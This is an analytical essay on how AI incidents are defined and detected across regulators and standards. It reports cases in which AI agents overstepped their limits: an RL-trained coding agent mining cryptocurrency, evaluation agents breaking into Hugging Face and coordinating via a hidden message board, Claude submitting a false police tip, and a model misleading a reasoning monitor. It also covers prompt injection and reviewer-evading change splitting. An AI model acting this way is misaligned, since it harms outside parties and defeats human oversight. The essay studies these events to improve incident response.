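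The Japanese definition refers to the tolerance of "society or an organization", which most naturally means that exceeding either one is enough. If a deviation had to exceed both, a company that tolerated everything would never have an incident, and there would be little point in mentioning society. If exceeding either is enough, 2,000 harmful answers a day are an incident when society doesn't tolerate them, whatever limit the company has written down.

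A company can be more or less tolerant of errors than society is. A bank may want its response team to investigate a single rude answer that the public would tolerate, and it is free to use staff time that way. Problems arise when the company tolerates an event that society does not. The event is then an AI incident by definition, but the people best placed to notice and stop it don't think it is one.

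Such gaps are likely because each company sees only its own share of the harm. If 1,000 companies each ran a chatbot like the one above, the chatbots would give a total of 20,000 harmful answers a day even if every company stayed within its limit. Quinn and colleagues describe the same problem inside a single enterprise, where the combined risk from several systems can be too great even after managers have dealt with each one. Companies also collect the revenue from their chatbots, while users bear much of the residual risk.

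Society's tolerance for risk is only partly written down, in industry standards and in laws, including the severity tests in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. A company has to guess the rest, and it may learn that it guessed wrong only when the public reacts. The safest policy is to write down an estimate of what society would accept and use either that limit or the company's own, whichever is lower.

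Tolerances also shift with experience. The Japan AI Safety Institute's warehouse scenario describes two outcomes of the same attack. In one, the manufacturer's agent ships goods without approval, and the company then cuts back its AI projects and returns to human operation. In the other, monitoring software blocks the order, and management is reassured and gives the AI more autonomy. After the first outcome, the company will probably tolerate much less next time.

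### What developers and response guides publish

AI developers have published many thresholds, but most concern what a model can do rather than what it has done. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers for each of several dangers. A model reaches the second tier for hacking, for example, if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Reaching that tier doesn't establish that an incident has occurred, since a model in it might never cause one and a much weaker model could.

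Under the same framework, severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion in losses from a single incident. This threshold helps OpenAI decide which risks to assess and reduce before it releases a model. It would be far too high for incident response, because nearly everything a response team handles would fall below it.

OpenAI has a threshold for AI safety incidents but doesn't disclose it in the framework. An internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan sets out how staff decide whether an event is an AI safety incident and how severe it is. The plan is meant to be broader than the legal reporting duties, so staff first decide how to respond and then check whether the law requires a report. The company has a separate response plan for cybersecurity incidents. Outsiders can't tell from the framework how many harmful answers OpenAI would tolerate,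 or whether one grave answer would be enough to count as an incident.

Anthropic has also published a compliance framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The contents list of its voluntary framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers risk reports, outside review and governance but has no section on the severity of incidents. Anthropic's experience with the policy is a reason for caution about fixed limits in general, because the company found its pre-set capability levels to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", with some models clearly approaching a threshold. Counting harmful answers is easier than measuring capabilities, but staff still have to agree on which answers are harmful.

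In its comparison of companies' safety policies, METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, noted that there was no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that covers capabilities with the potential for "large-scale societal harm". The institute found it unclear how members implement and use the agreement.

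Government guidance also relies on adjectives. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes "significant" uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Two competent teams could easily disagree about whether reading one forbidden file is significant.

Response guides are more forthcoming. Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* has four levels of severity, each with a deadline for responding:

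| Level | What has happened | Deadline | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0, critical | An agent has harmed people or systems, or is doing so now | 1 hour | Unauthorised payments, leaked personal data, discriminatory decisions |
| P1, high | An agent has got round a policy and could do harm | 4 hours | A successful prompt injection, a kill switch that fails |
| P2, medium | An agent behaves oddly, with no confirmed harm | 24 hours | Unexpected use of tools, gaps in the audit log |
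| P3, low | The controls have a fault that doesn't affect users | 1 week | A wrongly configured rule, missing documentation |

These levels are easy to use because staff don't have to estimate a rate. In the warehouse scenario, the agent followed hidden instructions, which would make the event at least a P1, and the unauthorised shipment would arguably make it a P0. At the critical level, staff are supposed to activate the kill switch immediately and cut the agent off from the network.

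But the workflow has no tolerance condition, so it covers events that the Japanese definition would exclude. Missing documentation is a P3 even though no AI system has misbehaved. The critical level also has no minimum amount of harm, so an unauthorised payment of one dollar is a P0, just like one of a million dollars. If the operator of the chatbot above applied the workflow literally, any of the 20 daily answers that hurt somebody would be a critical incident, and the operator would have to use the kill switch several times a day.

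## AI as the target of a security incident and AI as its source

Unlike the Japanese definition, the main definitions of a security incident have no tolerance condition and depend only on what an event endangers or which rule it breaks. An attack on an AI system fits these definitions well because the system is software that contains data. Events in which an AI system itself causes the damage are harder to classify, and US agencies proposed two new terms for them in 2026.

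### What has to be in danger

NIST takes its definition of a cybersecurity incident from the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020), a section of the federal law on government information security. An event qualifies if it actually or imminently endangers, "without lawful authority", the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. It also qualifies if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, a law, security policy, security procedure or acceptable use policy.

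Neither clause requires an outsider. A nurse who looks up a neighbour's medical file without authority endangers confidentiality. A clerk who plugs a private memory stick into an office computer against the rules causes an incident under the policy clause, even if the stick contains nothing harmful. Nelson and colleagues chose only examples with an attacker, but the law doesn't require one.

The international standard *Information security incident management* (ISO/IEC 27035-1, 2023) defines an incident in two steps. An event is an occurrence that points to a possible breach of information security or a failure of controls. One or more related events become an incident if they "can harm an organization's assets or compromise its operations". Incidents can be deliberate, accidental or environmental, and nobody has to have broken a policy. A flood in the server room counts, as does the theft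 of paper files. But the harm has to be to the organisation. If a company's chatbot tells a member of the public to take a dangerous dose of a drug, that person's injury doesn't meet this definition, although a resulting loss to the company might.

NIS2, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), applies mainly to medium-sized and larger organisations in certain sectors. Its definition of an incident covers any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that people access through network and information systems. The cause doesn't matter, but the compromise must have happened. An event that could have compromised data or services but didn't is a near miss. If an attacker sends a command to wipe a database and monitoring software blocks it, the blocked command is an incident in US law, because the danger was imminent,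 but a near miss under NIS2.

DORA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), applies specifically to banks and other financial firms. Its definition of an ICT-related incident has more conditions. The firm must not have planned the event, and the event must both compromise the security of network and information systems and have an adverse impact on data or on the firm's services. "Unplanned" is the closest that any of these definitions comes to the Japanese "unexpected", and DORA is clearer about whose plans count. If a bank's credit model starts turning down sound applicants while every system stays secure, the bank has an unplanned problem with its services but no ICT-related incident.

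Only one of the security definitions mentions AI. It comes from the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, produced by a CISA-led partnership between government and industry. As Raunak and Cihon quote it, the definition repeats the danger clause of US law but applies it to the AI system, any system that the AI system has "enabled and/or created", and the information stored on them. The part about created systems is very broad. If a coding agent wrote a company's payroll program last year, an attack on that program today would, read literally, be an AI cybersecurity incident, even if the company no longer uses the agent. The definition is also narrower than the law in one respect, because it has no policy clause.

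None of the five definitions requires an outsider. They differ in these ways:

| Definition | What the event must endanger or harm | Is a breach of policy enough? | If staff avert the danger just in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Information or an information system | Yes | Still an incident |
| ISO/IEC 27035-1 | The organisation's assets or operations | Only if it can harm them | Still an incident if it could have done harm |
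| NIS2 | Data or digital services | No | Near miss |
| DORA | The security of systems, and also data or the firm's services | No | Not an incident |
| CISA-led playbook | An AI system, systems it enables or creates, or information on them | No | Still an incident |

### AI as object and AI as subject

The White House's AI Action Plan tasked NIST with incorporating AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams. At a workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed separating incidents in which AI is the target from those in which it is the source. In an *AI cybersecurity incident*, an adversary compromises the security of an AI system. In an *AI-induced incident*, harm results from the use or failure of AI "aside from compromise of security properties". NIST divided the workshop's breakout sessions the same way.

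Raunak and Cihon use the playbook's definition for AI cybersecurity incidents. Their examples include prompt injection, model theft, training data poisoning, and the use of a model's answers to infer its training data. Attacks on suppliers or on the cloud computers that run the model also count. AI-induced incidents include the malfunctions mentioned earlier, such as hallucination, and deliberate misuse, such as a criminal getting help with a bioweapon or a state running hacking operations through several accounts with an AI provider. Raunak and Cihon suggest that NIST could limit the harms it covers, for instance to national security and public safety, which would exclude a chatbot that insults customers.

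The grammatical terms work well for simple events. The model is the object in "a thief copied the model" and the subject in "the model deceived a user". In the warehouse scenario the agent is both, because an attacker manipulated it and it then shipped the goods. The words "aside from compromise" make this an AI cybersecurity incident. That classification is defensible, since somebody has to find the planted text, but it gives the security team an event whose most urgent problem is a shipment that nobody ordered.

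Other cases are less clear. Raunak and Cihon class the theft of a model as an attack, but using distillation (training one model on another's outputs) to make an uncensored version as misuse, even though both the thief and the distiller get much of what the developer paid to build. The request for bioweapon help is misuse if the criminal simply asked and the model answered. If the criminal first had to trick the model with a specially written prompt, that prompt is an adversarial input, which is on the list of attacks.

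McGregor, who presented the AI Incident Database at the workshop, proposed that misuse in such cases is a security incident when the user gets past guardrails. This would include getting a company's hosted model to fulfil a request it isn't supposed to fulfil. It would not include misusing an unrestricted model on one's own computer, because there are no guardrails to get past. The rule is easy to apply, but it makes the label depend on how careful the company was. A company with no guardrails would have no security incidents of this kind, even if its model helped many criminals.

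*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) distinguishes several roles that AI can have in an incident. AI can be the target, which fits the playbook's definition. It can be used to deceive, which falls outside the definition, as when an attacker makes phishing emails more convincing or a defender sets up a decoy system. It can also make either side more capable, by running an attacker's whole campaign or helping a defender spot intrusions.

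NIST's guide doesn't assume that the response teams reading it use AI. Nelson pointed out that in some incidents only the attacker does, and asked what guidance would then suit these teams. A hospital that loses its patient records to an AI-run campaign has an ordinary cybersecurity incident. It must fix the vulnerability and restore its data, as it would after a break-in by a human. For the company whose model ran the campaign, the same event is an AI-induced incident, and its staff need to find and block the accounts involved.

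NIST published its report on the workshop, IR 8621, in November. More than 400 people had taken part. According to NIST, the report covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", so it keeps both sides of the May proposal. Besides updating the incident response guide, NIST wants to explore new resources to help model developers prepare, improve monitoring and evidence collection, get organisations to share information about incidents, and clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. The priorities NIST announced do not include a single definition of an AI incident. For now, the split between AI as target and AI as source is mainly a way to divide the agency's work, and an event that fits both categories will need both sets of guidance.

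### A standard for reports, still in draft

Raunak and Cihon also list ISO/IEC 25870 among the existing resources, but nobody can comply with it yet. Its full title is "Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data elements for reporting AI system incidents". An earlier proposal, BSI's *Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, had a more ambitious title.

ISO/IEC 25870 was a working draft in May 2026, according to *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, a set of slides by Garris, the project's editor. Work started in July 2025, and the target date for the finished standard is 19 October 2027. The slides also call the document a "Draft International Standard", which is misleading because that is the formal name of a later stage.

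The draft defines an AI system incident as an event associated with an AI system "that results or can result in harm", and it counts near misses as incidents. The phrase "associated with" covers AI as both target and source. An attack that takes down a hospital's diagnostic model is therefore an AI system incident if the outage could hurt a patient, but it is not one under the Japanese definition, because the model itself did nothing.

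The standard has 36 data elements, such as the type of harm, which build on 29 that the OECD developed. It deliberately leaves out who should report an incident, who should receive the report and the criteria for reporting, so it won't help anyone decide whether to report.

### What makes a control incident

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA defined a narrower kind of event with AI as its source, called a control incident. They wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. An event counts as a control incident only if it meets every element of the definition.

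A control incident requires one or more *agents* to act on their own towards a specified goal. The chatbot that told a student to die only produced text in a conversation, so its message is hard to count as a control incident, however bad it was.

The actions must be *uninstructed*, meaning that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take them. They must also be *significant*. The agencies leave severity scores for future work but ask organisations to set their own criteria and scores in advance.

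The actions must *compromise policies, controls or security measures*, which may be explicit or implicit. An explicit policy might be a written instruction to stay off the internet. Implicit ones are harder to define. Suppose a human has to approve every change that a coding agent makes, and the agent splits one risky change into 50 trivial ones that the reviewer approves with little scrutiny. The agent has followed the procedure exactly, but the operator obviously meant the reviewer to understand what the agent was doing.

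Finally, the operator must have imposed the policy or control *to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight*. The reviewer's approval has that purpose. An agent that breaks a code formatting rule, for example by indenting with tabs instead of spaces, has not caused a control incident, because the rule serves neither purpose.

The event may happen during development, testing or use, and it doesn't have to affect outsiders or put them at risk. If an agent switches off its own monitoring in a sealed test environment and staff restart the monitoring ten minutes later, that can still be a control incident.

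The definition does not require bad intentions. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) described the guidance as covering "rogue AI agent incidents", whereas the NSA (2026) announced it with the more neutral phrase "super intelligence related incidents". "Rogue" wrongly suggests bad intentions in many of the events that qualify. For example, an agent might delete its activity log only because the disk was full and it needed space to finish the job.

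An agent's behaviour can also be uninstructed even if the operator expected it. In the same guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to build their security on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An operator who takes this advice expects such behaviour but has not instructed it. The same distinction between predicting behaviour and permitting it makes sense of "unexpected" in the Japanese definition.

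The agencies value control near misses, which carried only a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming control incidents, because they may reveal gaps in the controls. Under US security law, by contrast, imminent danger is enough for an incident. Suppose an agent tries to copy files to an outside server and a network filter stops it. The attempt imminently endangered the files, so it is a cybersecurity incident under the danger clause. It looks like a control near miss, because the filter worked. But if the agent had written instructions not to contact outside servers, the attempt itself broke an explicit policy, and a strict reader could call it a control incident. Organisations should decide in advance how to record blocked attempts, which will probably be much more common than successful ones.

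### Where the two kinds overlap

According to a footnote by NIST, NSA and CISA, an AI system is the *source* of a control incident, while a system or information is the *target* of a cybersecurity incident. A single event can have both a source and a target of these kinds.

Suppose an AI agent is assigned to fix a bug in a company's ordering software. It needs realistic test data, finds a supplier's password in an old configuration file, and, without being told to, uses it to log in to the supplier's database. This is a control incident because the agent went well beyond its task, and a cybersecurity incident because it read the supplier's data without authorization. The company has to deal with an agent that breaks into systems, while the supplier has to change the password and find out what data the agent read.

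An agent might be asked to compare prices for laboratory equipment and given a company card to pay for access to price lists. It then finds a good centrifuge offer that expires at midnight and buys the centrifuge. This is a control incident if a purchase of that size is significant, because the agent's task was to compare and not to buy. But the danger clause doesn't apply, because the card was genuine, the seller's website worked normally, and nobody saw or altered any information that they shouldn't have.

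The agencies' examples outside the cyber domain include unauthorised financial transactions, contact with outside parties and the movement of physical machinery. They also include exploiting a misconfiguration that resulted from human error, but this example fits only some errors. If someone forgets to put a password on a database and an agent reads it, that is clearly a cybersecurity incident. The example does fit a mistake such as a spending limit entered with an extra zero.

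Most cybersecurity incidents are not control incidents. A gang that encrypts a hospital's files and demands a ransom does not need an AI agent, and if it uses one, the agent does the damage on the gang's instructions.

### Whether the old definition was enough

Some security teams may question the need for a new term, since the policy clause of US law already covers violations of security and acceptable use policies. The clause requires neither an attacker nor any danger to information. The company with the centrifuge could amend its acceptable use policy so that agents may buy only what their task requires. Another purchase like that one would then be a cybersecurity incident, and the existing response team could handle it under the existing plan.

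The agencies' footnote quotes the US definition in full, including the policy clause, and then describes a cybersecurity incident as one whose target is a system or information. That description fits the danger clause, but a breach of policy needn't have a target, so the distinction between source and target is less complete than the footnote suggests.

The old definition still misses some control incidents. The coding agent that split its risky change into 50 pieces broke no written rule, and it put no information at risk if the change was harmless. It is a control incident only because the agencies include implicit controls. A company could forbid this trick afterwards, but it can't write a policy in advance against every shortcut a capable agent might find. The agencies ask operators to tell agents clearly what their task and its limits are. The more of this an operator writes down as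 policy, the fewer control incidents will fall outside the policy clause.

The clause can also be read too broadly. It mentions violations of "law" without saying which law, so read literally, it would make a delivery driver's speeding a cybersecurity incident. Nobody applies it that way, because the statute is about information security. But using the clause to cover everything an AI system might do wrong requires a similarly broad reading. Illegal discrimination by a lender's model would then count as a cybersecurity incident, though a security team would have little idea how to handle it.

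The argument is even weaker outside the United States. The definitions in NIS2 and DORA have no policy clause, so a European firm could not use that argument to bring the centrifuge within either law. The CISA-led playbook has no such clause either, although it is meant to deal specifically with AI.

Even where the old definition applies, using it to classify an event records little about what went wrong. If an employee breaks the acceptable use policy, the company can talk to that person and close one account, but if an agent breaks it without instructions, every other copy of the same model may do the same the next day, under other accounts and for other customers. A response team that files both events as "policy violation" loses this difference. Organisations can reasonably keep their existing definition and response team, and add the label "control incident" when an agent acted on its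 own.

### When an attacker is behind the behaviour

The Japanese definition applies regardless of who or what caused an AI system to deviate, whereas the definition of a control incident depends on the cause. NIST, NSA and CISA count an agent's actions as instructed if they result from an adversary's prompt injection or from a backdoor that somebody deliberately built into the model (hidden training that makes it misbehave when it meets a certain trigger). Such attacks therefore can't be the primary cause of a control incident. In the warehouse scenario, the unauthorised shipment is an AI incident in the Japanese sense and a cybersecurity incident, but not a control incident.

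Separating these cases helps staff choose the right response. If an attacker planted the instruction, staff can remove it, look for other places where the attacker has left text, and try to keep the attacker out. If the agent acted without a planted instruction, there is no intruder to find, and the cause probably lies in how the developer trained the model or how the operator set the task. Mixing the two in statistics would also make it harder for a developer to tell whether its newest model oversteps more often than the last one.

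The two categories can overlap, however. For example, the planted text in the warehouse might tell the agent only to ship one pallet, and the agent might then delete the order from the records so that no one would cancel it. The attacker would have caused the shipment but not asked for the deletion, so the deletion could be a control incident within a larger cybersecurity incident.

Text written without harmful intent can also lead an agent to cause damage. Suppose an employee writes a reminder to a colleague in a shared document, "delete the old backups before Friday", and an agent reads it during another task and deletes the backups. The mechanism is the same as in a prompt injection, but the employee is not an adversary. If the employee also wasn't directing the agent on the operator's behalf, the deletion was uninstructed and could count as a control incident. It could not count as one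 if a saboteur had written the same words. Intent also matters for backdoors, since the agencies exclude only the intentional ones.

The two definitions also use different rules to judge behaviour. Whether something is a control incident depends only on the operator's own limits, not on wider ethical norms or safety standards. If an agent discovered that its operator was defrauding customers and emailed the evidence to a regulator without permission, that would probably be a control incident, but whether it departed from an ethical norm is debatable.

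In practice, the terms differ most in how early staff can use them. When the warehouse line starts up at night, staff can see that the agent has done something it had no permission to do, and if the shipment is serious enough, they can call it an AI incident straight away. They can't call it a control incident until they have ruled out an attacker, which means searching everything the agent read. This could take days, because the planted text was in an outside report that looked like all the others. Until then, the safest course is to treat the event as both a possible attack and a possible control incident, and to preserve the evidence for both.

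## Why AI incidents are often first detected as security incidents

When an AI agent does something it shouldn't, the first sign is often a security alert, because agents work through networks, accounts and machines that security teams already monitor. The Japan AI Safety Institute says this happens "in many cases", and some well-documented incidents fit that description closely. In others, the developer found the incident in its own records weeks or months later. Some harmful behaviour would never set off a security alert.

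### What an alert records

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to software that carries out the requests it writes, such as to run a command or open a web page. The software returns the result, and the model writes another request. A long task can take hundreds of these steps.

Many of the steps an agent takes leave a record. If it downloads a file, the firewall can log which machine made the connection, which address it contacted and when. If it logs in to a service, the service can log the account name. The machine can log which programs started and which files they opened. Security teams collect these records no matter who is using the machine, so they can notice an agent somewhere it shouldn't be even if they never planned for agents.

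But the records don't show the purpose of an action. A firewall log doesn't contain the agent's task, its reasoning or the document it had just read. The developer may have saved all of that in a transcript, but the people responding to a firewall alert may not have access to it or know it exists.

Account names don't always show who or what acted, either. In its technical report on a July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI explains that many of its research workloads shared a credential for an internal package service, which supplies agents with software they need to install. A log entry under a shared credential shows that the credential was used, but not which agent used it, or whether an agent used it at all.

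The same trace can therefore have quite different causes, as in these invented examples:

| What the logs show | If an intruder did it | If it is a misconfiguration | If an agent did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server contacts an unfamiliar outside address | Sending out stolen files | A backup job has the wrong address | Looking for a file that its task requires |
| One machine tries to connect to hundreds of others | Searching for a way further in | A monitoring tool is using an outdated list | Finding out which services it can reach |
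| Graphics chips run at full load with no job scheduled | Mining cryptocurrency | A finished job failed to stop | Running something that nobody asked for |
| A new administrator account appears | Keeping a way back in | A setup script ran twice | Making a later step of the task easier |

Responders start with the explanation that has usually been right. Suppose a company has investigated 200 unexplained outside connections over the years and traced 180 to misconfigurations and 20 to intruders. It then starts running agents, which cause another 20 over the same length of time. An analyst who blamed an agent for every such alert would be right only one time in 11. Checking for intruders early makes sense in any case, because an intruder may be stealing data while the analyst considers other explanations.

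Some incidents involve both an intruder and an AI fault, as in the warehouse scenario. In these cases, the security team makes a mistake only if it finds the attacker but never investigates why the agent obeyed.

### Firewall alerts from ROME's training servers

The clearest example is ROME, an open-source agent model for programming tasks. Its developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. ROME made these attempts in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments.

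According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, the team first noticed a problem through "production-grade security telemetry". Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, and the team met urgently. Some alerts were for attempts to reach resources on the internal network, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money.

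The team's graphs of training progress had not shown the problem, which is unsurprising because an agent can score just as well if it mines cryptocurrency while solving its task.

The developers first treated the alerts as a conventional security incident. They suspected they had misconfigured the controls on outgoing traffic or an outsider had broken in. Both were sensible guesses. Intruders often mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines, and a cluster built for training AI has a lot of computing power to steal.

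But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The strange traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes (single attempts at a task) in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In the model's logs for those episodes, the team found that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. Nobody had asked it to mine cryptocurrency or open connections to outside machines, and its tasks didn't require either.

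The matching times alone would have been fairly weak evidence. The software that managed ROME's sandboxes can run tens of thousands of them at once, so some agent is probably running code at almost any moment. The logged tool calls are much stronger evidence because they connect particular actions by the agent with particular traffic. The passage on the discovery doesn't give dates or the number of violations, so readers can't tell how common the behaviour was or how long it went on before the firewall detected it.

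Once the team knew what to look for, it went through the logs of its whole dataset and sorted the problems into safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. It still called them all "general-security issues", even after tracing the behaviour to its own model.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, seen from both sides

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found that something had broken into its production systems over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in its security telemetry, and it detected the compromise from a correlation between several signals.

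Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. The log of the attacker's actions contained more than 17,000 events. The company did not know which model the system used. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model (one anybody can download and run). Both possibilities imply a hostile user, and Hugging Face reported the incident to law enforcement.

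It also ran into the problem of ambiguous traces in a new form when its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack log. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder pasting in attack commands from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines.

The agents in fact belonged to OpenAI, which was measuring how well its models could hack. The evaluation, called ExploitGym, asks models to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The disclosures of the two companies, mainly OpenAI's technical report, make it possible to establish who knew what and when:

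| Date in 2026 | Who | What they learned or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | Saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders | Followed up a security alert about scanning on the internal network, traced it to an ExploitGym run, and advised that the run needn't stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's responders | Investigated an outage of the package service and found that someone or something had gained administrator access |
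| By 16 July | Hugging Face | Detected the intrusion, contained it and published a disclosure that blamed an AI agent running on an unknown model |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Received a security alert about unusual account activity and linked it to ExploitGym, but not to Hugging Face |
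| 20 July | Both companies | Compared evidence and concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Publicly identified its own models |

When OpenAI's responders investigated the alert of 27 June, they immediately connected the scanning with an AI evaluation, but they wrongly thought it didn't matter much. The mistake is easier to understand because ExploitGym's agents are supposed to hack. They will set off hacking alarms, and it takes a close look to see that they are hacking the wrong target. Assuming that such alarms come from agents could also let a real intruder go unnoticed.

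On 5 July the responders treated the event as a serious security problem. They took the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable paths and reported the vulnerability to the vendor. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents were on the internet again. The team had repaired the software that the agents had exploited, but the agents still had reason to look for another way through. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the people leading the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or how significant the communication between agents was, although another team had seen some of this in May.

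With a different label, the responders might have asked why the agents sought administrator access, as well as how they got it. That would have given them a better chance of finding the message board. This is easy to say with hindsight, and OpenAI says only that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which gives the company slightly too much credit. The alert of 19 July concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to the technical report, this was not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face intrusion because it was investigating this separate activity. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion three days before the alert.

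The two companies connected the incidents by combining details that neither could have interpreted alone. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When they warned Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers and the same outside account. Until then, Hugging Face had evidence of a break-in, OpenAI had the model's records, and each had treated its own event as a separate incident.

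OpenAI called the event a "security incident" in the title of its July announcement and "an unprecedented cyber incident" in the text. By 26 August it was also describing the agents' actions as "misaligned" with their assigned tasks, and its technical report mentions a separate review of how the company responds to "alignment incidents". The security label was correct, since agents had broken into another company's servers. The first alerts had also suggested that label, and OpenAI took several more weeks to publish an account of why its models behaved this way.

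An agent that breaks into a company has to do much the same things as a human intruder, which helps explain why ordinary alarms can catch it. Elastic, which sells security software, matched the stages of the Hugging Face intrusion to detection rules and reported that its products already covered those types of behaviour. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, and a suitable rule doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the alert in time. After the intrusion, Hugging Face promised that serious signals would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this had not always happened before.

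Another reason security tools detected the incident first is that other monitoring was missing. OpenAI says that the system-level guardrails in its public products would have recognised the agents' activity as unsafe, but it hadn't applied them to this evaluation. The claim is hard to test after the event. If it is right, the first alert could have been about a model's behaviour, and the security team would have learned of the incident later.

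### What Anthropic found in its own records

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several cases that hadn't begun with an intrusion alert. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers actions the company observed its Claude models taking in tests and internal work. In one group of cases, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, including the 20 visa applications mentioned earlier and a false tip about a murder.

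The tip dates from 18 July. Anthropic had asked the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was about an unsolved killing and had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

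Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Neither the company nor the police had known about it until then. The police department called the delay "unacceptable" and said the tip had been flagged as spam and nobody had passed it on to investigators.

No security team noticed, which is understandable. The police had put the form online for the public to use, and the model filled it in without breaking into anything. On Anthropic's side, a connection to an unfamiliar website would also have been normal, because the model's task was to visit random websites. Flagging the message as spam was reasonable, but an AI incident is easy to miss in a spam folder.

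The visa applications also went to a public government website built to receive that kind of submission. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude submitted one in May and 19 in August. An incomplete application may be a nuisance, but it doesn't look like an attack. If an alarm had drawn attention to the one in May, Anthropic could have prevented the other 19.

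Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases minimal. Even so, it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). This implies that Anthropic was not yet confident in its monitoring.

Incidents more serious than the October cases also came to light through Anthropic's records, which suggests that security alarms can miss more than harmless mistakes. Anthropic described four incidents in a September assessment in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it thought Claude might have been able to reach the internet.

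The scan missed some transcripts it should have covered. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while collecting material for METR's independent investigation of the incidents. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, in which a model broke into real systems. Its developer had been unaware of the break-in for about seven months.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. It first selected those with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed these. The search found the same four incidents and no others as bad or worse.

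These were real intrusions, which security tools are supposed to detect, yet Anthropic had to find them in transcripts. One probable reason is that a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the open internet. A firewall raises an alarm when traffic breaks one of its rules, so it raises none if the rules allow a connection by mistake. ROME's firewall worked because someone had set it up to flag that kind of traffic. The organisations that Claude broke into had their own security tools, but those could have shown only that somebody was attacking, as at Hugging Face.

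Transcripts also have a weakness, which is that a model's reasoning can mislead the monitor reading it. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. They would have missed the one it found most worrying, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. A firewall can't be misled this way because it doesn't receive the model's reasoning. Logs of actions and logs of reasoning fail in different ways, which is a good reason to keep both.

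### Harm that leaves no security trace

Many AI incidents involve no unusual connection, login or program. If a chatbot tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a drug, the user has logged in normally, asked through the proper channel and received the answer. A network log of this conversation would look the same as one of a harmless conversation. The violations that Sheahan's AI models found by reading ChatGPT conversations were of this kind.

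Biased decisions are even harder to detect, because people often can't recognise one by reading it. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of suitable applicants in most of a city but only 50% of equally suitable applicants from one district. Every refusal comes with a plausible reason, and many applicants elsewhere are refused too, so the harm becomes visible only when someone compares the two groups.

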